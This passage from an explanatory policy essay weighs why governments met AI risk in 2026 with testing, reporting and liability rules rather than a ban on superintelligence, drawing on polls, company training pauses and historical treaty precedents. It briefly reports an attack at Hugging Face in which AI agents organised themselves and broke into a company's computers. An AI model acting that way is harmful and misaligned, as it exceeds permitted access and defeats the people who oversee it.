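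These measures could make developers more careful. In the calculation above, liability reduces the gain from building superintelligence, and testing may reduce the risk. Neither would stop a company from building it. Sanders and Casar introduced a bill in Congress that month to ban superintelligence, but most of the political response focused on testing, reporting and liability.

Voters reacted in much the same way. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that figure from an AP-NORC poll. But Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Politicians who proposed testing and liability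 were therefore close to public opinion.

Companies were in some ways quicker to act than governments. In late September, Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter article *AI* that OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July, while governments were mostly "debating, drafting and waiting". But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it likes, and its competitors needn't join it.

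A shock can lead to a ban quickly. Governments adopted the cluster munition treaty 22 months after the 2006 war in Lebanon began. If the Hugging Face attack led to a superintelligence treaty at the same pace, governments would adopt it around May 2028. Norway offered to host talks on cluster munitions four months after the war began, but by early December 2026 no government had offered to host talks on a superintelligence treaty. The nearest equivalents were the Paris declaration and Burnham's Manchester Compact, neither of which proposes a ban.

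There are good reasons for the difference. The submunitions in Lebanon killed and maimed civilians, while the agents at Hugging Face injured nobody. A shock can also raise a government's estimates of both the danger and the potential gain, which have opposite effects in the calculation above. The attack may have done this, because agents that can organise themselves and break into a company's computers are frightening, but an intelligence service may want some of its own.

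A worse incident might have a greater effect, particularly if it frightened the American and Chinese governments equally. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. They agreed on a hotline eight months later and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August 1963. They moved that fast partly because they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958 and knew each other's objections. American and Chinese officials have discussed incident reports and testing methods, but have not publicly begun to negotiate a limit on training.
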